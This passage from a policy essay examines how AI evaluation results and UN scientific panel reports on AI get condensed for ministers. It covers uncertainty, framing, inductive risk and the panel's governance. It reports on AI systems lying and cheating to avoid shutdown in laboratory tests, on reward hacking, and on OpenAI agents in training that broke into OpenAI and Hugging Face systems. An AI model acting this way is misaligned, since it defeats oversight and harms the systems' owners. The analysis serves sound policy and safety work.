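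The researchers also combined the results of the individual tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A drafter could therefore write three sentences about the same trial, all of them true:

- AI made no significant difference to how many novices completed the tasks.
- Novices with AI completed the full series slightly less often.
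- AI raised novices' estimated chance of success on a typical task by 40%.

The first two sentences would reassure a minister, and the third would alarm one. A fairer sentence would be: "In a 2025 trial of 153 novices, AI had no clear effect on success in the laboratory, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling." It should include the year because the participants used models from mid-2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones.

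A null result can be good evidence of safety if the study is large enough. Before the trial, the researchers and the government could agree on the smallest effect that would matter, such as a 50% rise in the success rate. If the whole confidence interval for the effect falls below that level, the summary can state that the trial ruled out an effect of that size. Otherwise, the summary should call the result inconclusive.

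If a model fails all ten attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it fails all of 100 attempts, that upper limit falls to about 3%. "The model never succeeded" describes both results, but the second is far more reassuring.

### What the sentence should keep

These cases suggest that a summary sentence should keep eight things. For each one, the right-hand column gives a mistake that a reader could make if it were left out.

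| What to keep | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|
| System and version | The result applies to all AI, or to this year's models. |
| Safeguards on or off | Members of the public can get the same help from the product. |
| Task | Success at software means success at office work. |
| Success criterion | The system succeeds every time, or its work is ready to use. |
| Human baseline | The system matches an expert who knows the job. |
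| Sample and interval | The number is exact, or a null result proves safety. |
| Who ran the test | An independent body checked a result that came from the developer. |
| What the test cannot show | A laboratory result predicts what will happen outside it. |

A result can depend as much on the version of the test as on the version of the system. METR (2026) changed its estimates for many models in January when it moved to a larger set of tasks, so a minister who compares an old figure with a new one may mistake part of the difference for progress. METR also warns that it does not test every important model, so "the longest horizon METR has measured" is a safer phrase than "the longest horizon of any AI".

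Safeguards can raise or lower a test result, so the summary should say whether they were on. Researchers often turn them off to find out what a model can do, which shows what could happen if someone stole the model or found a way round its safeguards. A test with safeguards on is closer to what an ordinary user would experience. Otherwise, a minister cannot tell whether the result is about the model's abilities or its safeguards.

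The confidence interval is the item drafters are most likely to cut, because it looks technical, but leaving it out can change the message. For six successes in ten attempts, the interval runs from about 31% to 83%. A drafter who has no room for it should at least give the count, because "60%" alone doesn't show how small the sample was.

Most of this fits into one sentence. For the time horizon, a drafter could write:

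> METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 completes half of self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer about 12 hours (95% interval: 5 to 66 hours), but agents do worse on messier work.

The 33-word sentence leaves out the safeguards, which matter little for ordinary software tasks but a great deal for tests of cyberattacks or biological threats. A drafter can safely drop a condition if a reader would make the same decision without it. If the sentence has no room for a condition that would change the decision, the drafter should add a second sentence or leave out the number.

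Even a complete sentence describes behaviour in a test, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently elsewhere.

### Standards for the original report

A drafter can keep a condition only if the original report gives it, so several groups have proposed standards for what evaluators should publish. STREAM, which appeared in 2025, covers tests of chemical and biological risks in developers' published reports on their models. It asks developers to explain how the test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, and how they tried to get the best performance from the model. They should also report the model's results, a baseline for comparison and the reasons for their conclusion. Another standard, Evaluation Cards, followed in June 2026.

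STREAM's categories overlap with most of the eight items above, so a drafter working from a report that follows STREAM should rarely need to guess. But STREAM is written for specialists who want to judge the quality of a test, and it does not specify which details to keep in a sentence for a minister.

Evaluators still often leave out the most basic information about uncertainty. In a review from August 2026, 21 of 28 fairness results were single numbers with no uncertainty interval. Fairness tests check whether a system treats groups of people differently. If a report states only that a system's error rate is two percentage points higher for one group, an official cannot tell whether the system is unfair or the difference is due to chance.

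If a result is reported without a margin of error, the drafter should ask the evaluator how many people, tasks or attempts it is based on. For a simple success rate, the drafter can then quickly calculate a rough confidence interval. If the evaluator will not say, the drafter should tell the minister that the uncertainty is unknown.

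## Do official summaries overstate or understate the danger?

A summary can include every test condition and still leave a minister too calm or too alarmed. Climate researchers have argued for years about whether official assessments more often understate or overstate the danger, and both sides can cite real cases.

### The climate record

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama", tending to favour a less alarming estimate when the evidence supports several. For example, the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 put sea-level rise around the turn of the century at less than 2 millimetres a year, but satellites measured about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The paper also discusses forecasts of ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

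They attribute the bias to scientific culture more than to governments. Scientists value restraint and scepticism, so a colleague who makes a dramatic forecast risks looking less objective. If this is right, a panel that kept governments out of the drafting could still understate a danger.

The evidence from Brysse and colleagues is suggestive rather than conclusive. Fourteen years is a short time to judge a century-long projection, and a few chosen examples cannot show how often assessments err in each direction. They accept that some forecasts were too alarming, though they found fewer of these than ones that were too mild.

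The best-known error exaggerated the danger. The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts called the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Large glaciers can be hundreds of metres thick and could not melt that fast. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010.

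The false date appeared in a chapter of a 938-page volume but not in the summary for policymakers. On this point, an official who read only the summary was better informed than one who read the chapter. The error shows that an assessment can exaggerate a danger, but condensing the assessment did not cause the exaggeration.

The economist Richard Tol co-led the economics chapter of the 2014 report on impacts, but withdrew from the team writing its summary because he found the draft alarmist. He told the BBC that an early draft had presented the risks as manageable through adaptation and development, and that this message had since disappeared.

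The published summary only partly supports Tol. One of its three main parts is about managing risks and building resilience. It also gives a modest estimate of economic losses, 0.2% to 2% of income for about 2°C of further warming, with a warning that losses were more likely than not to be larger. Mach and colleagues' study of the same summary cannot settle the argument, because their counts do not separate firmer claims from weaker ones.

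Tol's complaint also differs from the one about the glaciers because measurements can't determine how much of a summary should be about adaptation, whereas glaciologists could check the 2035 date against them.

### The UN panel's July report

The UN panel's 2026 publications allow a closer comparison, because the panel and the UN described the same findings in reports, web pages and press releases.

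Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the July press release, in which co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. In the executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made a narrower statement: "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". An agent can violate an instruction without causing a catastrophe. But the panel also wrote in the same summary that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", so Bengio was combining two of its points.

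Like "cannot rule out", Bengio's wording gives no probability, but journalists made it sound more like a forecast. In the eWeek headline, Shein wrote that UN scientists warned AI "could cause" catastrophic harm. This is logically close to "cannot guarantee that it will not", but many readers will take it as a prediction.

The Jerusalem Post published a Reuters story with the page title *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, which wrongly presents science as what AI could harm. The headline above the story is accurate: AI "is outpacing scientific understanding, government policy". The story describes no catastrophic harm to science, and it reports that AI is speeding up drug and vaccine development. Someone may have run together the phrases "science currently cannot guarantee" and "catastrophic harm". The error matters because page titles often appear in search results,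 where a busy official may read nothing else.

The panel described shutdown avoidance more carefully in the executive summary than in the body of the report. In the summary, it wrote that "in laboratory settings" AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. In section 2.1, it wrote that deception is "increasingly observed in practice" and cited models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down", without mentioning a laboratory. A reader of that section could easily conclude that products in everyday use had done this.

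Someone checking the summary against section 2.1 would find a condition that the section lacks, and might delete it from the summary. It would be better to add the condition to the body. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, opened its story by reporting that some AI systems "had resisted human attempts to shut them down", and mentioned the laboratory only later.

Other differences between the summary and the body go in other directions.

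| Subject | Executive summary | Body of the report | Effect on someone who reads only the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shutdown | Seen "in laboratory settings" | No setting given in section 2.1 | Less alarmed |
| Chatbots that flatter users | "Linked to" severe incidents, "including documented deaths" | Lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to deaths | More alarmed |
| Automated chemistry laboratories | More than a tenfold increase in "the speed of materials discovery" | More than tenfold higher "data throughput" | More hopeful |
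| New kinds of work | "Over 60% of jobs in 2018" are new compared with 1945 | Roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940 | More hopeful outside the US |

The sentence about deaths is the hardest to judge because the deaths are documented, but whether the chatbots helped to cause them is still being argued in court. The panel is inconsistent about this link in the main text too, where it uses both "documented" and "allege".

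The two hopeful changes are easier to assess. A laboratory that produces ten times as much data does not necessarily find useful materials ten times as fast. An employment minister in Kenya or Peru who read the summary would not learn that the figure for new jobs is for the United States.

The panel promises an analysis "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". These four cases do not suggest a consistent bias, but mistakes in opposite directions do not cancel out, because the minister for science and the minister for online safety will act on different sentences.

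UN officials described the report's findings as more certain than the panel did. On the United Nations page for the report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, says that AI can displace workers and widen inequality where skills and institutions are lacking. He calls these realities "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". But the panel reviewed existing research, which is not the same as verifying it, and called the report preliminary. It also listed the effects on jobs among the subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions".

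### "Unravelling"

The panel's next publication was about a real breach. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. On its web page for the brief, the panel describes the incident as among the clearest real-world warnings so far of one way humans could lose control of AI. It also states there that the brief "does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control".

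The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), includes a similar caution. The panel says that the brief does not predict severe loss of control, but that this uncertainty is not "evidence that these systems will stay controllable" either. A minister should not conclude from this that disaster is coming, or that the lack of a forecast means there is little to fear.

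The panel's press release is worded more strongly than its web page. On the web page, the panel writes that stopping the agents does not demonstrate that humans will keep control of more capable ones, but in the press release it writes that stopping them is no assurance that humans can reliably control AI agents "today". The incident may well justify doubts about today's agents, but the difference matters because a minister might respond to the press release by suspending the government's use of agents now, and to the web page by funding research.

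Bengio's statement in the release could also make readers think, wrongly, that a product in public use had broken into another company. He said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents did compromise real systems, but they were in training and testing at the time.

The panel first left open whether today's safeguards will still work against agents that can understand them and plan around them. It then ended the paragraph with the phrase that spread furthest: "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." In trying to simplify its claim, the panel made it more certain, turning an open question about the future into a description of a collapse already under way.

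News outlets picked up the word the same day. It appeared in the headlines of Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* (2026) and The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026). The UN's news service used it in the opening sentence of a story that Global Issues republished as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

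| Text | What is unravelling |
|---|---|
| Press release | "the traditional model of safeguarding" |
| Xinhua | "Traditional safeguards for AI agents" |
| Common Dreams | "Current guardrails" |
| UN News, in Global Issues | "current firewalls" |
| The News International | "AI safety" |

A "model of safeguarding" is a general approach, such as designing protections in advance and expecting them to hold. Firewalls are tools that filter network traffic, so an official who read that they were unravelling might mistake this for a network security problem. "AI safety" is the broadest term, because it could include every protection on every AI system.

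The News International also attributes the sentence to the panel's report, but Xinhua attributes the passage to the press release. The word does not appear on the panel's web page about the brief. An official who wants to quote the word should cite the press release, or first find it in the brief.

Xinhua and the UN News story in Global Issues omit the most useful caution, which is that the panel did not predict severe loss of control. The News International includes it, below an alarming headline. UN News also explains misalignment as AI agents acting "in a similar way to a threat", while the panel describes it as agents pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions. The UN News definition would not help a minister understand what went wrong or what to fix.

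UN News said in its headline that the panel was calling for stronger safeguards. But the panel explains on its web page that the brief makes no recommendations and only reviews methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power as possible options. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, says in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The headline writer seems to have presented Lu's opinion as the panel's position.

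In September, the wording mostly became more alarming between the web page and the press release and headlines. The July executive summary erred in several directions. Two publications from one panel are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that officials should trust press material less than the report's own summary.

### The model or the company?

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accept that the breach was serious but argue that the panel's brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery inside the model. They say the system did what OpenAI built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts become the logical route when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and enforce few rules.

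They also question the panel's choice of case. They argue that starting with AI agents and "loss of control" made an ordinary failure of security and management look like a new kind of problem that needs new technical answers. Without that framing, the obvious questions would be who built the system, who ran the tests and what incentives they had to be careful.

The panel anticipates part of this criticism in a disclaimer in its brief, which Tucker and colleagues quote. The panel says that words such as "goal", "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds. It adds that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment".

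The critics reply that the panel does not stick to its own disclaimer. They quote one passage in which it compares the agents' written reasoning to a pattern from human psychology, and another in which it writes that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. The second passage does attribute a motive. A disclaimer near the start of a document will not help an official who sees only a quoted sentence from the middle.

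The press release's wording also supports the critics. The panel wrote that the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", without naming who overlooked them. In the next sentence, it described agents that "adopt goals of their own" as the graver concern. A minister would learn what the agents may do but not which company should have prevented it.

"Goals of their own" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Shea (2026) argues in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* that today's AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside, while living things have purposes of their own. This is compatible with the panel's claim, because training can impose a goal that the developers never intended. "Goals that their developers did not intend" would have avoided the ambiguity.

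Tucker and colleagues go too far when they write that this "is not a case of misalignment". The panel explains on its web page that training can produce misaligned behaviour through "reward hacking", or earning a high score through a loophole instead of doing the intended task. Tucker and colleagues describe much the same mechanism in their own account of a fixed goal and harmful shortcuts. A company can be at fault for careless testing even if the system was misaligned. The real disagreement is about who should answer for the breach and what governments should fix first.

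In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a related objection to the July report by tracing changes in official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU's 2024 AI Act restored the reference to design. The panel wrote in 2026 that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning who designs them or sets their objectives.

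Salvaggio thinks this makes autonomy look like a natural property of machines instead of a choice by their makers. Salvaggio adds that warnings about extinction are free advertising for AI companies, because they make the products sound powerful. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are correct.

The rest of the July report is better than its definition. The panel writes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio also credits it with a sentence that names "design and deployment decisions" as the main drivers of harm, but the panel left that sentence out of the executive summary. An official who reads only the summary learns that flattering chatbots have been linked to deaths, but nothing about the companies' design choices. Salvaggio's objection therefore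 applies more strongly to the summary than to the whole report.

Disputes about certainty and disputes about framing need different remedies. How likely agents are to escape human control is a question of certainty, and better evidence or a clearly stated range can narrow the disagreement. In a dispute about framing, both sides may accept every fact and still disagree about which fact should come first. A drafter can tell them apart by changing the subject of the sentence, as in these two versions:

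- AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test.
- OpenAI ran a test in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems.

Both versions are equally certain, and the panel and its critics could accept both. But the first leads a minister towards research on models, and the second towards rules for companies that test them. By this standard, the glacier error was about certainty, while Tol's complaint was mostly about framing, so printing a probability would not have addressed it.

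The two kinds of dispute can overlap. The panel wrote in the brief that some experts find human extinction plausible, others think it highly unlikely, and "no reliable estimate" is available. Tucker and colleagues object that this apparently neutral position still serves to justify concern. They argue that liability for corporate misbehaviour already gives governments enough reason to act, without appealing to a disputed catastrophe. They are right that a government can hold a company responsible for a break-in without first settling the chance of extinction. But liability mostly applies after the harm, and the panel notes that some losses may be too large for a single firm to cover. A government worried about those losses still has to consider how likely they are.

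### How much evidence is enough?

The choice between overstating and understating a danger is partly a question of values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

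Suppose that, given the evidence, a danger has probability p of being real. Let M be the harm done if a summary leaves out a real danger, and F the harm done if it warns of a false one. Warning does less expected harm than silence when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M).

| Cost of missing a real danger | Lowest probability that justifies a warning |
|---|---|
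| One ninth of the cost of a false alarm | 90% |
| Equal to the cost of a false alarm | 50% |
| Nine times the cost of a false alarm | 10% |
| 99 times the cost of a false alarm | 1% |

Two drafters could agree that a danger has a 20% chance of being real and still write opposite summaries, without either misreading the evidence. A drafter who thinks missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as raising a false alarm would include a warning, while one who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would leave it out.

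A mistake in a summary may affect its drafters differently from the public. The IPCC's glacier error led to months of criticism and an international review of the organisation, while its low estimate for sea level caused far less embarrassment. Scientists who remember this have a reason to understate the danger. People who write press releases may have a reason to overstate it, since journalists ignore dull ones. This could explain why the panel's wording became more alarming in September, though nobody has shown that it does.

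Scientists could report probabilities and let governments set the thresholds for acting on them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a version of this reply to Rudner in 1956. His main argument was that people use one hypothesis for many decisions, so no single standard of proof can suit them all. The evidence that a vaccine is safe might be strong enough to justify giving it to animals but not to children. Similarly, a 20% chance of a serious flaw in an AI system might justify a warning to hospitals, which would cause little disruption, but not a national ban. If the summary includes the 20% figure, each ministry can apply its own threshold.

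This is good advice when a probability is available. It also protects scientists from being accused of making policy, because elected governments decide which mistakes are worse.

Rudner had already considered the idea and thought it didn't solve the problem, because a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that 20% is correct, and could be wrong about that too. Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can hedge until no reasonable person would doubt the claim, for example by reporting a range instead of a single figure. This works as long as the range is narrow enough to be useful. If scientists can only say that the chance is between 0.1% and 50%, the range includes both the 1% and 10% thresholds in the table, so it gives little help to a minister who thinks a missed danger would be far worse than a false alarm.

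Fixed vocabularies cause a smaller version of the same problem. Katie Steele pointed out in 2012 that scientists advising governments often have to convert their beliefs into a standard scale, such as the IPCC's. An author who thinks an outcome has roughly a 65% chance must choose between "about as likely as not" and "likely", and may reasonably consider which mistake would do more harm. Printing the numerical estimate beside the word mostly solves this.

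Heather Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists make uncertain choices long before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting borderline cases as cancer risks exaggerating the danger and leaving them out risks missing it, but the government sees only the final rate.

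AI evaluators face a similar choice when test results are ambiguous. Suppose a model clearly tries to avoid being shut down in five of 100 test runs, and does something ambiguous in another 15. The evaluators could report a rate of 5% or 20%, and either would look like a plain result to a minister setting a threshold. But the lower figure is more likely to understate the danger, and the higher one to overstate it.

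Governments can therefore set the final threshold, but they cannot take over the judgements that produced the number. The authors can at least show the important ones. Here they could write, "The model tried to avoid shutdown in 5% of runs, or 20% if we include ambiguous cases." A minister who worries more about missing a danger than about a false alarm can then use the higher figure.

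## Who should write and approve the summary?

Someone has to decide whether a summary gives the lower figure or the higher one, and whether a sentence begins with the AI agents or with the company that ran them. The IPCC divides these decisions between scientists and governments. The international AI reports leave them to scientists, and national institutes to civil servants.

### The border between science and politics

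In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for scientists' efforts to persuade others that what they do is science and not something else. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who told audiences that science rested on observation and produced useful results when he compared it with religion, but presented it as the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn also studied a 1982 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, written while officials were considering limits on research that might help the Soviet military. The report separated basic science from technology and attributed most of the danger to technology.

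These cases suggest that people draw the line where it serves their purposes, so an official should ask who drew it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". But governments set that mandate, and the UN General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the panel to non-military AI. An official who finds nothing about weapons in the panel's summaries might wrongly conclude that scientists consider weapons a minor concern.

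The political scientist David Guston uses the term "boundary organisation" for one that answers to both scientists and politicians, involves people from both sides as well as mediators, and produces things that both can use. His main example, published in 1999, was the office at the US National Institutes of Health that patents and licenses researchers' inventions. Politicians could point to the patents as a return on public money, while researchers gained recognition and royalties.

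Careful design does not guarantee that an advisory office will survive, though a single office is weak evidence for a general theory. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and its staff set out policy options without choosing between them. Congress still closed it in 1995, after Republicans took control.

The best-known test of these bodies comes from a 2003 paper by David Cash and colleagues. They argued that scientific advice is more likely to influence action if it has three qualities:

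- Credibility: the evidence and reasoning are technically sound.
- Relevance, which they called "salience": the advice answers a question that decision-makers face.
- Legitimacy: the people affected think the process treated their interests and views fairly.

Improving one quality often weakens another. If government delegates help to write a summary, other governments may see it as more legitimate, but outsiders may trust the science less. If scientists take an extra year to check it, they gain credibility, but the summary may arrive after the minister has made a decision.

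Cash and colleagues based their account of these trade-offs on case studies, including groundwater management on the US Great Plains and El Niño forecasting. The cases show how the trade-offs arise but not how large they are. To measure them, someone would have to give the same findings to bodies with different rules and compare the summaries.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. also distinguishes an "issue advocate", who argues for one course of action, from an "honest broker", who sets out the available choices and what each would probably do. For example, an issue advocate might urge a minister to require filters on chatbots, while an honest broker would compare filters, licensing, liability and doing nothing. Pielke accepts both roles, but objects to advocates who present their favoured policy as what the science requires. His distinction is useful for sorting advisers, but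 he supports it with argument and illustrative disputes, and doesn't test which kind of adviser leads to better decisions.

The *International AI Safety Report* comes close to brokering in its last chapter, which spends about 50 pages on ways to manage risk without recommending any. Its chair, Bengio, is harder to classify because he also co-chairs the UN panel and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. In 2023 he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He can hold that view and still chair a fair assessment, but readers should know about it.

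The two international reports share other people too. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf belong to the UN panel and were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. If both reports reach the same conclusion, a minister should not count this as two fully independent opinions.

### Four designs

The table compares the IPCC and the two international AI reports with two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

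| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | UK and US institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors? | Governments and organisations nominate them, and the IPCC's Bureau selects | The chair leads the writing team; governments nominate only advisers | The Secretary-General proposes members, and the General Assembly appoints them | The institutes hire staff |
| Who may edit? | Governments and authors | The writers, after comments from others | The panel | Staff and their department |
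| Who may veto? | Governments can block a sentence; authors can reject wording that contradicts the report | No government; the chair has final responsibility | No government or UN office | Ministers, through the department |
| Who pays? | Mainly governments, voluntarily; authors are unpaid | The UK government commissioned it and hosts the secretariat with Mila | The UN, from existing resources, and voluntary donors | The UK and US governments |
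| Who publishes? | The IPCC | The UK government holds the copyright | The UN | The institutes |
| How long does it take? | Six to seven years for a full cycle | About a year | Four months for the first report, then yearly | Often weeks or months |
| Does it recommend policy? | No | No | No | They give technical guidance but do not regulate |

Only the institutes run many tests of their own, and they work closely with the ministers who need the results. But those ministers also decide what the institutes study. When the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. So if the institute's later summaries do not mention bias, that is not evidence that models are fair.

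Ministers can also add their own interpretation. In autumn 2025 CAISI published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But CAISI had tested a few models from one Chinese company, so its results are not evidence about French or Korean AI.

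Governments influence the UN panel less directly. According to the panel's FAQ page, the UN does not review or approve its findings. But the Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, under rules that allowed at most two per country. The co-chairs hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year. In 2027 the Assembly will also have a chance to decide whether the panel should continue. That gives the panel a reason to avoid offending governments, though nobody has shown that it has softened a finding.

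The panel also had to invent most of its own procedures. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke explains that developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give administrative guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. They could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, represented 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, so he knows the talks well but was not neutral.

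In the IPCC, a plenary of member governments sets the rules for preparing and approving reports. This makes the process slower, but outsiders can check whether a summary followed them.

### What full discretion gains and loses

The teams behind both AI reports had what they call "full discretion" over the content. The most obvious benefit of this is speed. The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its brief on the OpenAI breach appeared about two months after the incident ended, when the IPCC would still have been discussing an outline.

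Speed can reduce credibility, though. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Lack of time may explain some of the loose wording in the panel's publications.

Full discretion also prevents governments from deleting findings they dislike, as they did with comparisons between groups of countries in Berlin in 2014. The UN panel wrote in its executive summary that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and that companies in these two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Negotiators often fight over comparisons like these, but the panel could publish them without either government's permission.

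The main loss is that no government has to accept the result. Once governments approve an IPCC summary, they are not supposed to reopen its content in UN climate talks. Bommasani, citing earlier research, calls this the summary's "perceived binding force". A delegate in an AI negotiation, by contrast, can dismiss the UN panel's findings as the opinion of 40 people. IPCC approval does not commit a government to every finding, but a government that has spent a week agreeing a text will find it awkward to dispute the basic facts.

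Another loss is the close reading that suspicious delegates provide. China noticed that two temperature figures in the IPCC's 2023 summary did not match. The *International AI Safety Report* went to outside experts, government nominees, civil society groups and 18 companies, yet its executive summary said that AI had found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". A delegation that feared being embarrassed by the figure might have asked how anyone could know the total number of vulnerabilities. Reviewers who comment on a long draft have less reason to question every sentence.

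One proposal would keep some of this scrutiny without giving governments a veto. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommends that an expert committee draft the UN panel's annual report, and that an advisory council be allowed to review it and add footnotes. If governments sat on the council, they could footnote a finding they disputed but not delete it. A government could still make a solid finding look doubtful with a long footnote, but readers would see both the finding and the objection.

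### Did governments back the 2026 report?

Government backing for the report by Bengio and colleagues means less than many readers will assume. Twenty-nine countries, including Brazil, China, France, India, Japan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The nominees gave "technical feedback only", and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

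The United States is not on the list. Bengio said that it commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The US Commerce Department, which was named on the 2025 report, did not explain the change. The US government may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international agreements in general, as it had just left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Officials therefore should not cite the US absence as evidence that American scientists rejected the findings, especially since many of the writers work at American universities.

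The chair's office said in a press release, carried by PR Newswire, that the report was "backed by" a group of advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. Only 29 of these were countries, and nominating an adviser does not mean endorsing the text, so it would be wrong to shorten this to "backed by 30 countries", though it is an easy mistake to make. It would be more accurate to write, "Twenty-nine countries nominated advisers, but no government approved the report." Ministers from the UK and India did, however, write forewords supporting it.

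The United States also objected to the UN panel. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, a US representative, Lovelace, said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence. She also criticised the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The UN says three of its bodies reviewed the candidates independently.

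Other governments had different ideas of a legitimate panel, so no choice of members could have satisfied them all. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records that the UK stressed independence and rigour, China wanted the panel to focus on helping countries build capacity, and Iran wanted it to listen to developing countries. Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated.

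The UN panel has the stronger claim to geographic legitimacy because its members come from all five UN regions. The *International AI Safety Report* names 33 writers, and nearly all of those who list an institution work in Europe or North America. One exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. The nominated advisers come from a much wider range of countries, but they do not decide the summary's content.

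Line-by-line approval might not have kept the United States involved. Being able to change the text could have given American delegates a reason to stay, but it could also have let them block sentences about American companies or left the other governments waiting for an agreement that never came. Without line-by-line approval, the report lost American support but came out on schedule with its findings intact.

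### The dispute over the UN panel's donors

The General Assembly gave the UN panel no new budget. It told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies, foundations and others to make donations, which had to be public. A journalist asked Guterres how the UN could pay for this when it was running out of money. According to a UN transcript, he replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding".

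In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, published a week after the report itself, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) identify the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. They found no amounts or conditions, no split between money and help in kind, and no declarations of members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they object that outsiders have no way to check.

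They disclose connections of their own. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received a grant from the Omidyar Network.

The dispute grew in September, four days after the panel released its brief on OpenAI. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) reported for the British outlet Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. According to the headline, which named OpenAI and Anthropic, the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but this does not mean it admitted that they changed a finding. Nothing so far shows that a donor influenced any sentence in the panel's publications.

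The UN relies on disclosure to protect the panel's independence. According to its FAQ page, members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The resolution requires the UN to publish donations, but not members' declarations, so the panel can follow the rule without the public learning what any member declared. This matters because, according to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies.

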